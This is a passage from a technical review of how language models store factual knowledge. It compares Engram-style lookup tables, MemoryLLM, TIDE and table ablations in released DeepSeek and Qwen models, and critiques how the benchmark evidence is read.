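At equal size, Engram raised the BBH score by 5 points but the PopQA score by only 0.2, which suggests that its main benefit is not better storage of facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses several early layers to work out what a familiar phrase refers to, while Engram can supply a vector for the phrase in layer 2, which leaves more layers for other work. They cite an experiment on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which the vector at "Wales" seemed to represent the country in layers 1 and 2, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana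 herself only in layer 6.

Some of the paper's measurements fit this. The vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resemble those at about layer 12 of the experts-only model. In a 12-layer model with a single Engram module, the module worked best at layer 2. Retrieval of several items hidden in a long text also rose from 84.2% to 97.0%, which the paper attributes to attention having less work to do on neighbouring tokens. If that is right, Engram takes over some of attention's work as well as some of the feed-forward layers', and the gain in reasoning is weak evidence of where either kind of model stores its facts.

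Part of the gain may not require stored knowledge, because giving the upper layers information about the current tokens again seems to help by itself. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took finished models, averaged the embeddings of the last few tokens, and added the result to the residual stream wherever the two vectors pointed in similar directions. This required no new weights or training, yet the average score over ten benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in each of six models. Gains reached 4.3 points on a programming test but never exceeded 0.3 on PopQA. The programming test has only 164 problems, so 4.3 points is about seven problems, but the pattern is similar to Engram's.

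### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also suppressed Engram's output in the trained model. The model kept 29–44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, and 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the answer. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of parametric knowledge, but warn that the model was never trained without it.

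The experts-only model's score casts doubt on the broader reading of this result. It scored 48.8 on TriviaQA without any tables, whereas the Engram model would score about 15 without its tables (29% of 50.7). Experts can evidently hold most of the knowledge that TriviaQA requires. The Engram model may have stored that knowledge in its tables instead. Or its experts may hold many of the facts, but the model may be unable to retrieve them without the tables it uses to recognise names. Either would produce the same collapse, so removing the tables shows that the model needs them to answer the questions, but not that they store the facts.

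### Feed-forward layers that see a single token

*MemoryLLM*, from researchers at Apple, turns the feed-forward layers themselves into a lookup table. In every layer, the feed-forward layer receives the token's original embedding x₀ instead of the residual stream:

next h = h + Attention(h) + FFN(x₀)

In this architecture, the feed-forward output depends only on the current token, so the output at "Merkel" is the same whether the previous word is "Angela" or "Una". After training, one can calculate the output once for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and store the results. Only attention can combine the two parts of a name, and no feed-forward layer can respond to the combination.

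With this design, the model can still predict text, but considerably less well. With 737 million weights and 50 billion training tokens, *MemoryLLM* reached a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary Transformer of the same size and 23.2 for one with 265 million weights. A version called Flex-MemoryLLM gives three eighths of the feed-forward weights to a linear module that does take the residual stream as input. At about 1.2 billion weights in total, it performed nearly as well as the ordinary model.

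So the feed-forward layers do some work that depends on context, and a minority of their weights may be enough for most of it. In an ordinary GPT, the other five eighths may also use context, since nothing stops them from doing so. If a model can't enrich "Angela Merkel" as a unit, its performance might also drop much more on questions about people than on an average token of web text.

The researchers tested what the context-free layers contribute by scaling down the layers' output in a model with about a billion weights. At half strength, accuracy fell by 70% on LAMBADA and 39% on ARC-Easy, but by only 4% on Winogrande and 1% on BoolQ. They interpreted this as a sign that recall suffered more than reasoning. But Winogrande questions have two options and the model started at 52%, barely above chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Its 62% on BoolQ is about what a model would get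 by always answering "yes". LAMBADA, which they count as a recall task, involves predicting the last word of a passage and was designed so that people need the whole passage to guess it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that these layers specialise in knowledge.

### Token information at every layer

Three months later, much the same group published *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the ordinary feed-forward layers and adds tables beside them. They argue that an ordinary model can lose information about which token it is processing. A token's embedding enters the residual stream only once, before the first layer, and rare tokens have poorly trained embeddings because training seldom updates them. The vectors for "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" stayed close together through most of the network when the two words appeared in otherwise identical sentences.

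This limits what a feed-forward layer can do. Suppose two input vectors are a distance δ apart, the layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most L, and the right outputs are C apart. Then the layer must miss at least one of the right outputs by

(C − Lδ) / 2

or more. With C = 10, L = 20 and δ = 0.1, the outputs can be at most 2 apart, so at least one of them is off by 4 or more. Extra neurons don't help unless they also raise L, which would make the layer more sensitive to every other small change in its input. As with the inexact keys that Garcia and colleagues studied, a model can thus fail to recall a fact that it has ample room to store.

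TIDE gives each token a vector in each of K tables. At every layer, a small router computes from the residual stream how much of each vector to add, and it can also select an empty slot that adds nothing. In a model with about a billion weights, adding 24 tables raised the average over eight benchmarks from 61.4 to 63.7. However, the model with tables was much larger than the one without, because the tables hold about 6.3 billion numbers (3.15 gigabytes at four bits each), several times as many as the rest of the model.

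The tables helped most with rare tokens. With eight tables, the loss fell by 0.70 on the rarest tenth of tokens, which about doubles the probability of the right token, and by 0.07 on the most common tenth. In the last layer, the router gave the empty slot 53% of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89% for the most common. The ordinary layers evidently predict common tokens nearly as well without the tables.

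### Tables in released models

At least two large released models now have tables of this kind. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion weights and another 51 billion in tables for short token sequences. Its designers found that larger tables kept lowering the loss after benchmark accuracy had levelled off. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 552 billion weights in its main network and 196 billion in Engram tables. These tables also cover sequences of four tokens, which is long enough for "capital of France is", so Engram could in principle supply "Paris" at the last position of that prompt without help from attention.

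Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row of the tables to zero in both models.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, tables at zero | Qwen, intact | Qwen, tables at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

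Without its tables, DeepSeek's model kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% for the research model of January 2026, whose main network is far smaller. DeepSeek's model seems able to recall well-known facts without the tables, but it depends on them heavily for obscure subjects. Without them, it did worse on PopQA than Qwen's model, whose main network is less than a quarter of the size. The difference probably reflects how much each model came to rely on its tables during training, since DeepSeek's larger network can hardly lack room for the facts.

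In a milder test, Chen and colleagues compressed each number in DeepSeek's tables to about one bit. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 points for the least-known quarter of subjects and by 1.5 for the best-known. The intact model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, while the compressed one named Ellen Gilchrist. The gates were several times larger at the tokens of "Pianoplayers" than at the word "The". Compression hardly changed the gates in general, and using the compressed tables only for the gates did not lower accuracy, so the loss came from damage to the content of the rows. That content could be the author's name, or a description of the book precise enough for later layers to find the author.

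### The same job done differently

The fact that a table can take over a task from ordinary layers does not show that those layers did it the same way. Engram fetches one vector for "Angela Merkel", while a GPT goes through several steps involving both attention and feed-forward sublayers. The two methods can leave similar information in the residual stream, but the table's success doesn't show which sublayer held the facts. The remaining layers also train alongside the table, so they may learn something different from what they would have learned without it.

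A model does not always use the table it has. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models that were trained with Engram-style tables but whose gates nearly closed. The average gate value ended up at 0.0141 or less, and removing the tables made almost no difference. The report attributes this to hash collisions, since each table had only about 1.7 million rows, compared with about 16 million in DeepSeek's. Whatever the cause, these models use their ordinary layers for what DeepSeek's model does partly with its tables.

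A swap like those Dugan and colleagues made with feed-forward layers and Ravfogel and colleagues made with embeddings would test storage more directly in models that do use their tables. Researchers could rewrite the rows for "Pianoplayers" to point to another author while still identifying the same novel. If the model then named the new author and still answered other questions about the book correctly, the rows would hold the fact itself, not just information the model uses to retrieve it from elsewhere.
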